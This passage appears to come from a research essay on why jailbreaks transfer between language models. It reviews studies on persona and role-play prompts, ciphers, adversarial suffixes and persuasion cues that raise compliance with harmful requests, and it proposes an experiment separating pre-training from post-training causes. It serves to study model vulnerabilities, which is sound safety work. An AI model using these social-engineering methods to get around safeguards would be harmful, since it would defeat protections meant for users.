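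If models learn the same social habits from similar text, a social jailbreak that works on one model should often work on others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, report that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. They suggest that natural-language prompts exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

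An earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes how the team applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each prompt from 20 open chat models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts, by checking how often both models placed the same prompts close together. Very similar models always shared many of their weaknesses, while less similar models varied in how many they shared.

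To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the imitating model's own refusals so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse. Similarity rose in each pair, from 0.28 to 0.42 in one case. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then became more likely to work on the model it had imitated.

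Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw than gaps in safety training. Their conclusion fits the inheritance account but doesn't show that the flaw comes from pre-training. All 20 models had gone through post-training, which could have made them more alike. In the imitation experiment, later training on harmless answers changed how much the models' weaknesses overlapped, without any new pre-training.

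Ciphers may also transfer poorly because some models can't decode the request. The smallest model had only half a billion parameters. A fairer comparison would include only models that understand the cipher.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* notes that nonsense strings often transfer between models, so transfer is not unique to social prompts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that directly alter a model's internal representations. These attacks succeed on the original model but fail on others. Transfer may therefore depend partly on whether an attack uses the input that all models share.

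Jailbreaks transfer between different developers' models, but unevenly. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports that a persona developed on GPT-4o mini cut refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on Qwen2.5 14B, which comes from a different company. But a role-play prompt that worked on 86% of 317 requests to GPT-4 failed on all of them with Claude 1.3.

### When models agree and when they don't

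In the Wharton experiment, all seven principles of influence raised compliance on models from three developers. The inheritance account predicts this result. A gap in refusal training explains it less well, because each cue and its matched control should have been about equally unfamiliar to the model. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, the cue should have made little difference. However, the same pattern would appear if all three companies had rewarded the same habit in later training.

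Jordan's experiment with retreat after a refusal gives the opposite impression, since the technique raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others. Among the three models it shared with the Wharton study, the retreat lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance and had no clear effect on the other two. So the choice of models can't explain why only one of the studies found agreement among them. The cue, the requests or both must contribute to the difference.

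A single habit inherited from human text should not reverse direction between models, so the reversal suggests that post-training plays a role. But differences between companies don't fully explain it, because Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gained 26 points while its Haiku 4.5 lost 16. Models from the same developer can differ in training, size and ability.

In Jordan's controls, all nine models responded to the concession in the same direction but differed in how an earlier refusal affected them. The shared response could come from human text, while the effect of an earlier refusal could depend on how each model learned to refuse. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the requests were for opinions about institutions.

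The evidence that post-training lets these weaknesses persist is stronger than the evidence that pre-training creates them. Anthropic apparently trained Claude 1.3 to resist role-play attacks, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the past-tense weakness from GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it, so these weaknesses aren't permanent. The evidence that models inherit them from pre-training is mainly that finished assistants have similar weaknesses. Lu and colleagues found a direction like the Assistant Axis in Gemma before post-training, so the model had already learned a related distinction between characters. But they didn't show that social cues already changed the model's willingness to help.

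### What a decisive experiment would compare

None of these studies settles the matter, because none measures the effect of the same social cue on harmful requests in a base model and in the assistant built from it. A better experiment would start with one base model and train several versions that differ in a single ingredient. Each version would receive the same requests in plain form, with a social cue, with a matched control, and in an unfamiliar but non-social wording. The accounts then make different predictions:

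| Version of the model | Inherited habit | Rewarded agreement | Gap in refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The cue already raises compliance | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Trained to refuse plain requests only | The cue's odds ratio stays about the same | Little or no effect | Social and non-social rewordings both beat the plain request |
| Trained on human ratings as well | Little further change | The cue's effect appears or grows | Little further change |
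| Pre-trained on text in which the cue has the opposite effect | The cue lowers compliance | No change | No change |

The result could easily be a mixture. Researchers should compare odds ratios as well as percentages, and use several independently written prompts for each cue.

Base models are awkward to test because they don't consistently help or refuse. Researchers could present the request as part of a written dialogue and compare the probabilities the model assigns to a helpful reply and a refusal. They would also have to check the pre-training data. Recent data probably includes many conversations with chatbots, so a base model could learn to respond like an assistant before post-training begins. A model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release would give a cleaner test.

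The last row of the table is the most direct test of inheritance, but pre-training a large model to reverse one social habit would be very expensive. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a cheaper design, pre-training small models on balanced or imbalanced mixtures of simple copying tasks and then training them to refuse one of the tasks. A similar experiment could pre-train some small models on invented dialogues in which people help relatives more than strangers, and others on dialogues with the reverse pattern, then give both groups the same refusal training. Small models might not learn social cues as large ones do, so a positive result would show that inheritance can happen, but not how much it contributes to the weaknesses of a commercial assistant.
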